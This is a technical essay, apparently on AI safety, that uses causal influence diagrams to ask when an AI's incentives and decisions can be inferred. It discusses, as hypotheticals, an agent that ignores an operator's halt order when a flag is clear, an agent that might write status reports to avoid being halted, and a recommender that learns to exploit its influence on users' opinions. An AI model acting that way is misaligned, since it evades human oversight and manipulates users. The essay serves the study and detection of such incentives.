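Without the second drug, the models predict the same outcome for every patient, so no amount of data from the original setting can distinguish them. In both, treatment 1 is better, with a recovery rate of 60% compared with 40% for treatment 0. With the second drug, treatment 1 is still better in model A, at 80% compared with 20%, but treatment 0 is better in model B, at 80% compared with 40%.

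Models A and B disagree only about patients whose Z would otherwise be 0. For example, a patient with L = 3 normally recovers under treatment 0 but not under treatment 1. According to model A, the second drug reverses this, while according to model B it changes nothing. Nobody has seen such a patient with Z = 1, so the records cannot show which model is correct.

An AI that had learned model B would switch to treatment 0 and expect 80% of patients to recover. In fact only 20% would, compared with 80% if it had stayed with treatment 1.

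An observer who left out the two-headed arrow would miss this danger. Without a hidden common cause, patients who have Z = 1 because of the drug would fare the same as patients who would have Z = 1 even without it. All of the latter recover under treatment 1, and half recover under treatment 0. The observer would confidently predict that the AI will choose treatment 1 and that this choice is right.

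### How far the records narrow the prediction

Bellot and colleagues call an AI grounded in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities there for every decision:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every d.

V is the set of observed variables, P_d is their actual distribution when the AI takes decision d, and P̂_d is their distribution according to the AI's model. The grounding assumption may be reasonable for an AI that learned by reinforcement in that environment. The observer also needs outcomes for every decision, so the AI must have tried both treatments.

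The observer can rule out a decision if it is suboptimal under every model that fits the records. An AI is weakly predictable after a given change if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. When there are only two treatments, the two definitions are equivalent.

The bounds for the medical AI come from splitting the patients into two groups. The two in five with L = 1 or 4 have Z = 1 anyway, so the drug changes nothing for them and the records show how they will fare. For the other three in five, the records contain no evidence about what happens when Z = 1, so anywhere from none to all of them might recover.

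Under treatment 1, everyone in the known group recovers, so the overall recovery rate is between 0.4 and 1. Under treatment 0, only patients with L = 4 in that group recover, so the rate is between 0.2 and 0.8. The advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which is its value in Model B. The advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1 could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both numbers are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

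Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this reasoning. Suppose that the AI sees some context c before it decides, such as the patient's age, and that the change fixes Z at z. If Y is 0 or 1, the lowest and highest expected utilities of decision d that fit the records are

low(d) = P_d(Y = 1, c, z) / [P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z)]

high(d) = [P_d(Y = 1, c, z) + 1 − P_d(z)] / [P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z)].

The AI is weakly predictable if and only if low(d) > high(d\*) for some pair of decisions d and d\*. The observer can then rule out d\*. The medical AI receives no context, so both denominators are 1 and the formulas give the bounds above.

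This condition is hard to meet. Let p be the share of patients with Z = 1 before the change, and let a and b be their recovery rates under the better and the worse treatment. If the treatment does not affect Z and there is no context, ruling out the worse treatment requires p(a − b) > 1 − p. Since a − b is at most 1, p must exceed one half. In the example p is 0.4, so the observer could not have made a prediction whatever the recovery rates were. With the example's rates of 1 and 0.5, p would have to exceed two thirds.

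### Weaker and stronger assumptions

Bellot and colleagues recalculate the bounds under several weaker assumptions:

| What the observer assumes | Lowest advantage of treatment 1 | Lowest advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and the drug fixes Z at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| As above, but the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The drug fixes Z at 1, but the AI pursues a proxy for recovery | −0.64 | −0.82 |
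| There is no drug, but the share of patients with Z = 1 rises from 40% to 90% | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about Z changes, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

The second row is an estimate from randomly sampled distributions close to the recorded one, and this sampling can miss the worst case. Moving 0.1 of the probability in the least favourable direction gives −0.6 and −0.9.

The proxy in the third row is the AI's own measure of health, which is assumed to agree with at least 90% of actual recoveries. This lowers the guaranteed success of treatment 1 from 0.4 to 0.36. The assumption does not limit how the AI rates patients who stay ill, so treatment 0 might always succeed by the AI's measure. The bound is therefore 0.36 − 1 = −0.64.

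The fourth row describes a move to older patients, for which tighter bounds are possible. The last row holds for any records. If the observer and the AI know only that something about Z has changed, past behaviour cannot rule out any decision.

The paper also considers an AI that ignores small differences in expected utility. The observer can then rule out a decision only if another one is better by more than a threshold λ, rather than by more than zero.

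The bounds narrow if the observer also has records from several environments, for instance from experiments that fixed some of the variables, or knows something about the causal structure. Suppose the records include a variable W, such as exercise, and that among patients with the same W, recovery does not depend on whether Z = 1 arose naturally or through the drug. The observer then knows the recovery rate for each value of W and is uncertain only about how common each value will be once everyone takes the drug. If blood pressure does not affect W, the observer also knows how common each value will be and can predict the AI's choice.

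### How strong the hidden cause would have to be

The bounds allow for a hidden cause of any strength, even one that completely reverses who recovers. Sensitivity analysis instead measures how strong the hidden cause would have to be to overturn the conclusion an observer would reach without it. Bellot and colleagues mention models by the statisticians Zhiqiang Tan and Paul Rosenbaum that limit this strength using quantities such as odds ratios.

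A simpler measure is enough for the medical example. The drug moves 60% of patients from Z = 0 to Z = 1. Let s be the most that their recovery rate with the drug can differ, under either treatment, from the rate of patients who have Z = 1 anyway. If s = 0, treatment 1 has an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In the worst case, the hidden cause lowers the moved patients' recovery rate by s under treatment 1 and raises it by s under treatment 0. For s up to 0.5, the advantage is then at least

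0.5 − 0.6 · 2s = 0.5 − 1.2s,

which is positive as long as s is below about 0.42. An observer who is sure that the hidden cause shifts recovery rates by less than 42 percentage points can predict treatment 1 after all. Model B requires a far stronger cause, since under treatment 1 it lowers the moved patients' recovery rate from 1 to 0.

### What the AI believes about harm and fairness

An observer might also want to know whether the AI regards its own decisions as harmful or unfair. Bellot and colleagues define a belief as any probability statement that follows from the AI's model. They write in their introduction that the AI's view of fairness and harm "can provably not be inferred from observing its behaviour alone". Their theorems support this for fairness but only partly for harm.

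A decision harms a patient if the patient fails to recover but would have recovered under a baseline decision. The share of patients harmed is at least the baseline's recovery rate minus the decision's recovery rate, and at most the smaller of the baseline's recovery rate and the decision's failure rate. Without the second drug, 60% of patients recover under treatment 1 and 40% under treatment 0. Choosing treatment 0 instead of treatment 1 harms between 20% and 60% of patients in every model that fits the records. So the observer can infer that a grounded AI believes this choice would harm at least 20% of its patients.

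The formula printed in the harm theorem is wrong because it uses the decision's recovery rate where the failure rate belongs. If both treatments always worked, the formula would imply that the decision harms every patient.

The paper measures fairness by comparing the expected utility of a decision for members of one group with what it would have been if they had belonged to another group. The definition used for the grade predictor depends instead on whether the decision itself would have been different. Suppose the observed average utility in the group is m. The average in the imagined case can't be observed and could be anything from 0 to 1, so the gap lies between −m and 1 − m. This range always contains zero, so behaviour can never show that the AI considers a decision unfair. Nor can it show that the AI considers the decision nearly fair, because the range is always one unit wide.

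An appendix covers direct discrimination, the effect of group membership when all other variables stay fixed. Behaviour does limit the gap in this case, so the paper presents it as more favourable. But the formulas imply a range that always contains zero and is at least one unit wide, so the observer cannot reach either verdict.

A limit on the hidden cause's strength would put bounds on the fairness gap. Suppose that a decision gives an average utility of 0.7 in one group and 0.6 in another, among people who are alike in every recorded respect that group membership does not influence. If group membership and utility have no hidden common cause, the fairness gap for the second group is 0.1. Now suppose that, because of a hidden cause, the average utility that members of the second group would have had in the first group could differ from 0.7 by up to s. The gap is then between 0.1 − s and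 0.1 + s, so the verdict of unfairness is guaranteed only if s is below 0.1. When the observed difference is small, even a weak hidden cause could overturn the verdict.

### Agents that cope with every change

An earlier theorem seems to conflict with these limits. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that performs well after a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received a treatment. To make good decisions there without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases and symptoms are related.

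The theorem covers changes that alter a variable without reference to any other, such as fixing it, adding a constant or swapping 0 and 1, and random mixtures of such changes. It assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred and responds optimally to each one. The agent's choices then determine the graph and all the probabilities for the variables upstream of the utility, except in rare cases where a variable never affects the expected utility. If the agent falls slightly short of the optimum, an observer can still recover an approximate model, but it may lack weak arrows.

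The proof looks for mixtures of changes at which the agent switches its decision. Suppose the medical AI knows that each patient receives the second drug with probability q, but not which patients do. According to model B, treatment 1 has an advantage of 0.2 without the drug and −0.4 with it, so its overall advantage is

0.2(1 − q) − 0.4q = 0.2 − 0.6q.

An AI with model B therefore switches to treatment 0 once q passes one third, while an AI with model A does not switch at any q. An observer who sees where the switch happens can calculate the −0.4 from it.

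The two results are compatible because they assume different evidence. The bounds use behaviour from one environment or a few, whereas the theorem requires good behaviour after every change. An observer who has watched the AI after a change no longer needs to predict its behaviour there. Observing the AI with only the original patients cannot show that it is robust, because an AI with model B makes no mistakes until the second drug arrives.

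Carey has two reservations about using the theorem to analyse incentives. Real AI systems cannot respond well to every possible change, so they do not always have a causal model of their environment. Even if a system has one, the knowledge may be spread over thousands or millions of weights, where designers cannot easily read or change it. Richens and Everitt's method partly addresses the second reservation, because it recovers the model from the agent's choices instead of its weights. They tested it on simulated environments with two hidden binary variables. Applying it to a deployed system would take a very large number of experiments, including some that change variables nobody observes.

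The theorem is also limited to tasks where the decision does not influence any other variable that affects the utility, as in classification. This excludes the tasks in which control incentives arise. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to other tasks. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on this extension, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

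A recovered graph would be enough for the tests that exclude incentives. Measuring the strength of an incentive requires more than the effects of interventions, which are all the theorem yields. Carey illustrates the difference with a second model of the sprinkler and the lawn. If its probabilities are chosen to match the original model, 10% of lawns are always healthy, 80% are healthy exactly when the sprinkler is on, and 10% are never healthy. (The thesis gives 5%, 90% and 5%, which do not quite match.) In both models, the lawn is then healthy with probability 0.9 after do(S = 1) and 0.1 after do(S = 0).

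If a lawn is healthy with the sprinkler on, the probability that it would have been healthy with the sprinkler off is 0 in the original model and one ninth in the second. The definition of a control incentive involves the same kind of counterfactual question, so even an agent that knew the effect of every intervention might not be able to answer it.

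## A loan applicant and several graphs that fit the data equally well

The two models of the medical AI had different equations but the same graph. Records can also fit several graphs equally well, and collecting more of the same records does not help a modeler choose between them. The modeler can then keep all of these graphs as candidates and check which conclusions hold in all or most of them.

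A detailed method for handling several graphs at once comes from research on people, not AI agents. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) studies algorithmic recourse, which means advising people turned down by an automated system on what to change to get a different decision. Its diagrams describe the applicant's circumstances, such as savings and debts, and have no decision or utility nodes, but the method carries over to diagrams of agents.

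### Markov equivalence

Suppose a bank has records of its customers' savings S and debts B. Their joint distribution can be written in two ways:

P(S, B) = P(S) · P(B | S) = P(B) · P(S | B).

The first way matches the graph S → B and the second matches B → S. Every joint distribution can be written both ways, so the records alone give no reason to prefer either graph.

With three variables, the records can rule out some graphs. Suppose income and debt are correlated overall but independent among people with the same savings. Three graphs imply this pattern: the chain income → savings → debt, the reversed chain debt → savings → income, and the fork income ← savings → debt. A fourth graph, income → savings ← debt, implies the opposite pattern because both arrows point into savings. The records therefore rule out the fourth graph but not the other three.

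These three graphs form a Markov equivalence class, the set of all graphs without cycles that imply the same conditional independences. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs are in the same class exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same pairs of arrows that meet head-to-head, counting only arrows where the variables they start from are not directly connected.

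A partly directed graph shows the whole class in one picture. It has an arrow where the direction is the same in every graph in the class, and a plain line where it differs. The picture for the three graphs above is income — savings — debt. In the earlier burglar alarm example, every connection keeps its arrow because the class contains only one graph. The arrows from burglar and earthquake meet head-to-head at the alarm, and reversing alarm → call would create new head-to-head meetings.

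The direction of one plain line can restrict the direction of another. The two lines in the income example can be directed in four ways, but only three of the resulting graphs belong to the class. The number of graphs in a class can grow exponentially with the number of plain lines.

Finding the class from data requires assuming that there are no hidden common causes or cycles, and that every independence in the data comes from the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel out.

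### The mortgage applicant

In Li and colleagues' opening example, a bank has turned down a mortgage applicant. The data do not show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving, and the causal graphs for these two possibilities are equally likely. The lowest-cost action under each graph fails under the other. Setting both savings and debt succeeds under either graph, at a cost of 7.

This can happen with simple numbers that lead to the same total. Suppose that savings and debts vary equally among applicants, and that an applicant with $1,000 more of one has, on average, $750 less of the other. The bank approves anyone whose savings minus debts reach a threshold. This applicant is $7,000 short and cannot directly change either amount by more than $5,000. The cost of an action is the amount, in thousands of dollars, that the applicant has to save or repay.

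| Action | Gain if savings reduce debt | Gain if debt prevents saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 4 more | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Repay 4 | 4 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 |
| Save 4 more and repay 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If savings reduce debt, saving 4 more also lowers the debt by 3. If the arrow points the other way, the debt doesn't change and the bank rejects the application again. Setting both amounts directly replaces both equations with constants, so the arrow between savings and debt no longer matters. The applicant pays 3 more to do this, though the extra savings alone might have lowered the debt.

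### Two rules for several graphs

Li and colleagues fit a separate model to each candidate graph G and calculate a margin for each action a:

Δ(a; G) = E[h] − 0.5 − γ · SD[h].

Here h is the score the bank's classifier would give the applicant after the action, and the bank approves scores of at least 0.5. SD[h] is the standard deviation of that score under the fitted model. The number γ, which is 2 in the main experiments, sets how much extra margin an action needs when its outcome is uncertain. An action succeeds in G if its margin is at least zero.

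The worst-case rule picks the cheapest action that succeeds in every candidate graph:

minimise cost(a) subject to Δ(a; G) ≥ 0 for every G.

The weighted rule gives each graph a weight π_G, with the weights adding up to 1, and adds up the weights of the graphs in which the action succeeds:

R(a) = Σ_G π_G · 1[Δ(a; G) ≥ 0].

The bracket with the 1 equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if not. The rule picks the cheapest action with R(a) ≥ 1 − ε, where ε is the largest share of graph weight in which the action is allowed to fail. In the mortgage example with equal weights, R is 0.5 for each cheap action and 1 for the combined action.

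The worst-case rule sometimes leaves no action at all. Suppose the applicant can change only savings and the bank looks only at debt. Under the graph in which debt prevents saving, no change in savings affects the debt. So no action succeeds in both graphs, even if savings do reduce debt in reality.

Li and colleagues built an experiment in which this problem appears gradually. A central variable is connected to 19 outer ones, and the applicant can change only the central one. At most one arrow can point into the centre, because two would meet head to head. The class therefore has 20 graphs. In the true graph, every arrow points outwards. In each of the other 19, a different outer variable causes the central one, so changing the centre has no effect on that variable.

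The experiment has 100 constructed applicants who fall short of approval by different amounts. All could succeed under the true graph. But in one of the other graphs, the effects of changing the centre cancel out in the classifier's score, so no action helps anyone and the worst-case rule serves nobody. With equal weights, the weighted rule serves 100 applicants at a required weight of 60%, 95 at 80% and 38 at 90%, and all of these applicants' actions succeed in the true graph. The researchers designed the classifier to produce this decline, so the experiment does not show how often the problem arises in practice.

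### When a looser rule helps fewer people

In a second experiment, a looser rule did harm. Its 20 variables form a chain, which again gives a class of 20 graphs, and the researchers fitted the equations to 128 observations. They then looked for recommendations for 1,000 applicants:

| Requirement | Applicants who got a recommendation | Recommendations that worked | Recommendations that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
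| Success in all 20 graphs | 341 | 251 | 90 |
| Success in 80% of the graph weight | 436 | 184 | 252 |
| Success in one graph picked at random | 433 | 181 | 252 |

Relaxing the requirement gave 95 more people a recommendation, but 67 fewer people got one that worked. The weighted rule was barely better than picking one graph at random.

Li and colleagues point out that an action can meet the 80% requirement while failing in four of the 20 graphs, and that the true graph can be one of the four. The shape of the chain makes this likely. The arrows in each graph run outwards from a different starting variable. In the true graph, they run from the first variable to the last. Applicants could change only the first variable, the last one, or both. In 18 of the graphs, the starting variable lies between these two, so changing either end affects nothing else. These 18 graphs give the same predictions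 and together have 90% of the weight, so an action that succeeds in them passes the 80% requirement, whatever it does in the true graph.

The worst-case rule always takes the true graph into account as long as that graph is among the candidates. Its 90 failures came from errors in the fitted equations. In a separate test on linear chains, where the researchers supplied the correct equations, every action the rule recommended worked.

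Relaxing the rule can also help more applicants. In a simulated loan problem with eight candidate graphs, where applicants could not change their savings directly, the worst-case rule produced 19 recommendations for 1,000 applicants, of which 17 worked. Requiring success in only half of the graph weight raised this to 202 recommendations, of which 186 worked. Someone who doesn't know the true graph cannot easily tell in advance whether relaxing the rule will help.

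### Where the weights come from

The weights on graphs within an equivalence class have to come from knowledge of the subject or from further assumptions, such as assumptions about the form of the equations. Observational data cannot supply them, just as the logs could not change the probability of the switch in the recommender example.

Li and colleagues weight graphs equally when they have no reason to prefer one, but equal weights can still favor one causal claim over another. In the chain example, equal weights on the 20 graphs put 90% of the weight on the claim that neither end of the chain influences anything, which is false in the true graph. A modeler who instead gave equal weight to "the first variable has effects" and "it has none" would get very different results from the same candidates.

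Another option is to resample the data many times, learn a graph from each sample and weight each graph by how often it appears. These weights help gauge errors due to a small sample, but they do not determine the direction of an arrow that would be ambiguous even with unlimited data.

Badly chosen weights can produce worse recommendations than equal weights. On another set of 20-variable chains with 500 applicants, equal weights and an 80% requirement led to 205 recommendations, of which 162 worked. When 80% of the weight went to a single wrong graph, chosen because it made actions look more effective than they were, the number of recommendations rose to 258, but only 38 worked. Success in that one graph was enough to meet the requirement.

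The result also depends on what the modeler averages. The weighted rule adds up successes, but a modeler could average the classifier's scores instead. Scores of 0.9 in one graph and 0.2 in another average 0.55, which is above the bank's threshold even though the action fails in the second graph. In a simulation with three variables and six graphs, averaging the scores produced recommendations for 99% of applicants, but only 4% of these worked. The 80% rule produced recommendations for 94% of applicants, and 84% of these worked. The worst-case rule produced them for 92%, and all of them worked.

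Even a good weighted total doesn't show in which graphs an action fails. Li and colleagues advise reporting those graphs along with the total. The same advice seems right for safety claims, because the consequences of failure can differ greatly between graphs.

### A reversed arrow in an agent's diagram

An appendix to Carey's thesis has two agent diagrams that differ only in whether Y causes W or W causes Y. The two variables always have the same value, 0 or 1, and the utility is U = W + D. Both diagrams have the same joint distribution under every policy.

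Suppose an AI agent checks a halt flag W before each job, and let Y be an operator's order to halt. The agent sees the flag but not the order. In the logs, the order and the flag always match. The operator's order may set the flag (Y → W), or an automatic monitor may set the flag and the operator's order may just copy it (W → Y).

Carey's utility is not suitable for studying how the agent responds, because D = 1 is the best choice whatever the agent sees. Let D = 1 mean that the agent halts, and let U be 1 if D = W and 0 otherwise. The arrows stay the same. Running the tests from Everitt and colleagues on each graph gives:

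| Property | The order sets the flag (Y → W) | The order copies the flag (W → Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information in the order | Excluded | Excluded |
| Response incentive on the flag | Allowed | Allowed |
| Response incentive on the order | Allowed | Excluded |
| Value of control over the order | Allowed | Excluded |
| Control incentive on the order or the flag | Excluded | Excluded |

With these equations, every optimal policy follows the flag. The agent therefore obeys the operator if the order sets the flag. If the order only copies the flag, the agent will carry on when the operator orders a halt while the flag is clear. Carey's original utility makes the row on value of control easier to illustrate. If Y and W are equally likely to be 0 or 1, control over the order would raise expected utility from 1.5 to 2 in the first graph and add nothing in the second.

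Li and colleagues' rules are for choosing actions, but a modeler can apply them to safety claims by checking which candidate graphs a claim holds in. The claim that the agent has no control incentive on the order holds in both graphs, so it passes the worst-case rule. The claim that the agent responds to the order fails that rule because the second graph rules it out.

Under the weighted rule, the answer depends on the weights. If the modeler gives the first graph a weight of 0.9, the claim that the agent responds to the order passes an 80% requirement. But the remaining 10% represents the possibility that the agent ignores the order whenever the flag is clear, which is when the order would be needed most. The worst-case rule is therefore better for a claim like this.

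The designer can also look for a change that works in both graphs, as the mortgage applicant did. Suppose the agent reads the order instead of the flag, and its utility is 1 if D = Y and 0 otherwise. Every optimal policy then follows the order, whichever way the arrow between Y and W points. But the designer has to remove the information link from the flag. If the agent could still see the flag, and the order only copies it, following the flag would yield the same utility as following the order, so a policy that does not respond to the operator would also be optimal.

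### Decision makers who are unsure of the graph

So far only the modeler has been unsure of the graph, but the decision maker in the diagram may be unsure as well. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, extend a classic theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage showed that someone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if they maximised expected utility using their own subjective probabilities. In the causal version, these probabilities apply to a family of causal models. If the models differ only in their graphs, the decision maker chooses the action a that maximises

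Σ_G π_G · E_G[U | do(a)],

where E_G is the expected value according to graph G.

Unlike the two rules above, this formula accounts for how much is at stake. Suppose approval is worth 10 to the mortgage applicant, who believes with probability p that savings reduce debt. Saving 4 more has an expected value of 10p − 4, and the combined action has a value of 10 − 7 = 3. Saving alone is better only if p is above 0.7. If approval is worth 20, p has to be above 0.85. A fixed 80% threshold would give the same recommendation in both cases.

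Averaging can also hide a difference that matters for safety. For the agent that reads the halt flag, following the flag is the best policy in both graphs, so this policy maximises the weighted sum for any weights. The agent therefore has no reason to find out which graph is correct, and an observer can't tell from its choice whether it responds to the operator.

When several decision makers are unsure of the graph, each must also consider what the others believe. *Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium* (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante, 2019) studies games in which no player knows the causal model. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) develops this into a "causal Bayesian game", which uses multi-agent influence diagrams. These diagrams contain the decisions and utilities of several agents. All players agree on which diagrams are possible, but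 each has private beliefs about how likely they are and about what the other players believe. No directed path may connect the decisions of different players.

In Vonk and colleagues' example, an attacker decides whether to attack and a defender decides whether to defend. In one diagram the attacker knows the defender's capacity to retaliate, and in the other it does not. The attacker is certain that it lacks this knowledge, while the defender considers both diagrams equally likely. They report an equilibrium in which the attacker does not attack and the defender does not defend, meaning that neither would gain by changing its strategy alone. They note that in this example uncertainty about the graph only changes the payoffs, and that richer cases may be much more complicated.

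The printed definition of the equilibrium is flawed because it maximises each player's utility separately for each graph and multiplies the result by a belief. Multiplying by a positive constant cannot change which strategy is best, so the beliefs have almost no effect. For them to matter, each player would have to maximise a sum over the graphs, as in the formula for a single decision maker.

The framework also requires someone to specify several diagrams, how likely each player thinks each diagram is, and what each player believes about the others' beliefs. Vonk and colleagues refer to existing methods for obtaining such probabilities from human experts, but accept that the complexity may hinder practical use.

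Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, avoid probabilities over models altogether. Their motivating example is a hospital that wants a safe policy for prescribing cholesterol medication but does not know exactly how strongly cholesterol affects the risk of heart attacks and similar events. The modeler gives each uncertain coefficient a range. The method finds the worst combination of values and then the policy π that does best against it:

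maximise over π the minimum of E[Y(π)] over all mechanisms in 𝒰.

Y is the outcome, and 𝒰 is the set of mechanisms that the modeler considers possible. The method assumes that the worst versions of all the mechanisms can occur together, which makes the resulting policy cautious.

This approach handles unknown numbers better than unknown arrows. It assumes that the modeler knows the direct causes of every uncertain variable. A coefficient range that includes zero allows for a missing arrow, so the method can handle a doubtful arrow like the one in the recommender example. But no coefficient can reverse an arrow, so for savings and debt the modeler would have to analyze each direction separately and take the worse result. When Avery and colleagues gave their method graphs with some wrong parents, its worst-case estimates became more variable. They leave uncertain structure and averaging over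 models to future work.

### When the true graph is not a candidate

All of these methods account only for the graphs that the modeler has included. Li and colleagues start from a given equivalence class and assume no hidden common causes. In practice, an algorithm would usually have to learn the class from limited data, and one missing or reversed arrow can exclude the true graph. An action can then succeed in graphs that carry 100% of the weight and still fail in reality.

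Some omissions are harmless. Suppose that income influences both savings and debt, neither of which affects the other. This graph is not among the mortgage applicant's two candidates, but saving 4 more and repaying 3 still gives a gain of 7. But suppose instead that repaying debt leads the applicant to close a credit account, and that the bank deducts 1 for the closure. The gain is then only 6, and the bank refuses the mortgage. Since neither candidate includes the credit account, both rules would have recommended the action with full weight.

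A modeler can guard against this by adding more graphs, but the worst-case rule then becomes harder to satisfy. In the simulated loan problem, when applicants could not change their savings directly, the rule produced 200 recommendations with the four graphs in the equivalence class. Adding four graphs from outside the class reduced that number to the 19 reported above.

For the agent with the halt flag, both candidates exclude a control incentive on the order. But suppose the agent also writes a status report that the operator reads before deciding whether to order a halt. If the agent earns utility for finished jobs, it could gain by writing reports that make a halt less likely. Neither candidate contains the report, so their agreement is not evidence that this incentive is absent.

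Experiments can reduce the set of candidates and sometimes show that it is incomplete. In *Causal Discovery and Prediction*, Blondel (2023) uses each candidate graph to predict the effect of an intervention, carries it out, and discards the graphs whose predictions were wrong. In one example with four candidates, setting X and Y and then observing Z is enough to identify the true graph, while setting Y alone leaves two graphs. Blondel's algorithm looks for the cheapest sequence of interventions, and the number of candidates limits how many it needs.

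Two interventions would be enough to test the candidate graphs for the halting agent. The operator could first order a halt while the flag is clear. If the flag changes, the order sets the flag. If it doesn't, the only remaining candidate is that the flag determines the order. The engineers should still test that candidate by setting the flag by hand and watching whether the operator orders a halt. If no order follows, both candidates are wrong. A maintenance schedule, for example, might cause both the flag and the orders.

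## A recommender trained on a model of its user: one graph, two safety conclusions

A safety conclusion can be wrong even when every arrow in the graph is correct, and adding more candidate graphs does not help in that case. This can happen with a redesigned version of the recommender whose posts influence its user's opinions. Carey and colleagues proposed the redesign in 2020, and Everitt and colleagues included it in their 2021 paper. The original recommender earns utility for clicks, while the redesigned one earns utility for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts, based on the opinions the user held before seeing the posts.

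In the new diagram, an arrow runs from the user's original opinions to the user model, which the recommender observes. The recommender's utility is the number of predicted clicks, which depends on the model and the posts. The posts still influence the user's opinions, but no arrow leads out of the influenced opinions, so the control test rules out a control incentive on those opinions. The test still allows one on predicted clicks, so the recommender should continue to pick posts that suit the user.

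Everitt and colleagues add the condition that the model must predict what the original user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw that post on its own. The graph does not show whether the designers did this.

### Cats, pandas and two sets of training data

Armstrong and Gorman (2021) criticised the redesign in *Counterfactual control incentives*. In the comments on their post, Koen Holtman gave an example of what the redesign can achieve. A recommender offers a user up to five posts in a row, and the user leaves after declining one. The user clicks a cat post with probability 0.5 and the first panda post with probability 0.4. But anyone who clicks a panda post becomes a panda fan and clicks every panda post after it.

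Five cat posts get 0.5 + 0.5² + … + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts get 0.4 · 5 = 2, so a recommender that maximises actual clicks shows pandas. If the predictions come from the user's original opinions, every cat post has a predicted click probability of 0.5 and every panda post has one of 0.4, so the redesigned recommender shows cats.

Suppose the designers instead fit the user model to old logs in which some users were offered five cat posts and others five panda posts. Of every 100 users in the panda group, 40 click the first post and then all four that follow. That makes 200 clicks on 260 offers, a click rate of 77%. The table compares this with a world in which panda posts don't change anyone's opinions.

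| | Panda posts create fans | Panda posts change nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate for cats, from either kind of data | 50% | 50% |
| Click rate for pandas, one post per user | 40% | 40% |
| Click rate for pandas, from the old logs | 77% | 40% |
| Choice with the one-post model | Cats | Cats |
| Choice with the model from the old logs | Pandas | Cats |

With the old logs, the recommender shows pandas only in the world where pandas change people's opinions. It has learned to use that influence, although its utility never refers to anyone's changed opinions.

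To keep influence out of the predictions, Carey and colleagues suggested either showing each user only one post in the training data or using a model that assumes posts are independent of each other. The model fitted to the old logs does assume independence, since it gives every panda post the same click rate. This doesn't help here because the logged clicks already reflect the influence.

### Mechanism nodes

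*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes this ambiguity in the 2021 diagram. The paper is mainly about algorithms that find agents from experiments, and uses a kind of diagram that can show the difference between the two user models.

A mechanised causal model is a structural causal model with both object-level variables, such as posts and opinions, and mechanism variables. Each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism variable, which specifies how that object-level variable depends on its object-level parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. Mechanism variables are similar to the node Θ, which earlier stood for an unknown dependence, but they can also have arrows between them. These arrows can form cycles, for example when two players each adapt to the other's strategy, but the object-level graph must be acyclic.

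Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can go left or right on icy ground. It slips to the wrong side with probability 0.25, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.7. If somebody changes the 0.9 to 0.1, a mouse that goes right finds the cheese with probability only 0.3, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left. An arrow therefore runs from the mechanism that places the cheese to the mouse's decision rule.

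A change to a mechanism applies in every round, so the agent has a chance to adapt. An intervention on an object-level variable applies in a single round, after the agent has settled on its rule. For example, if someone moves the cheese once without warning, the mouse's rule stays the same.

For a recommender whose user model comes from old logs, the arrows between mechanisms arise as follows:

1. The opinion mechanism describes how users' opinions respond to posts. Suppose it changes, and panda posts start creating fans.
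2. The logs now contain more panda clicks, so a model fitted to them predicts more clicks for the same posts. This gives an arrow from the opinion mechanism to the utility mechanism, which describes how predicted clicks depend on the user model and the posts.
3. Training for predicted clicks now favours panda posts. This gives an arrow from the utility mechanism to the decision rule.

The whole path is

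opinion mechanism → utility mechanism → decision rule.

Kenton and colleagues say that the recommender can then count as influencing people in a goal-directed way, because it adapts its behaviour to how its posts change them. If the designers train the model on one post per user, the first arrow is missing. The object-level graph is the same in both cases. Which case applies depends on whether recommendations had already influenced people when they made the clicks that trained the model.

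Kenton and colleagues describe fitting a model to past user data as common practice, and Holtman explains why it is hard to avoid. Designers can't learn enough about a person's opinions from that person's clicks alone, so they have to pool data from many users, for instance by sorting users into interest groups. This makes it very difficult to separate original opinions from influenced ones. Using only one post per user would solve this, but it would discard most of the data and might make the recommendations much worse.

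The control test still correctly shows no control incentive on the user's influenced opinions, but this does not imply that training won't produce a recommender that exploits its influence. There is also no uncertain arrow to add to the diagram. An arrow from this user's influenced opinions to the predicted clicks would be false, because the prediction depends on the opinions of earlier users.

If a modeler added those earlier users to the diagram, a path would run from earlier posts through earlier users' opinions and clicks to the user model. An appendix to *Discovering Agents* shows how to merge repeated rounds like these into one, which turns a path through past data into an arrow between mechanisms. In the longer diagram, the ordinary test would give a warning if a single recommender chose the posts in every round and maximised its utility over all of them, because a directed path would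 then lead from its early posts through opinions to its later utility.

### When incentive tests can be trusted

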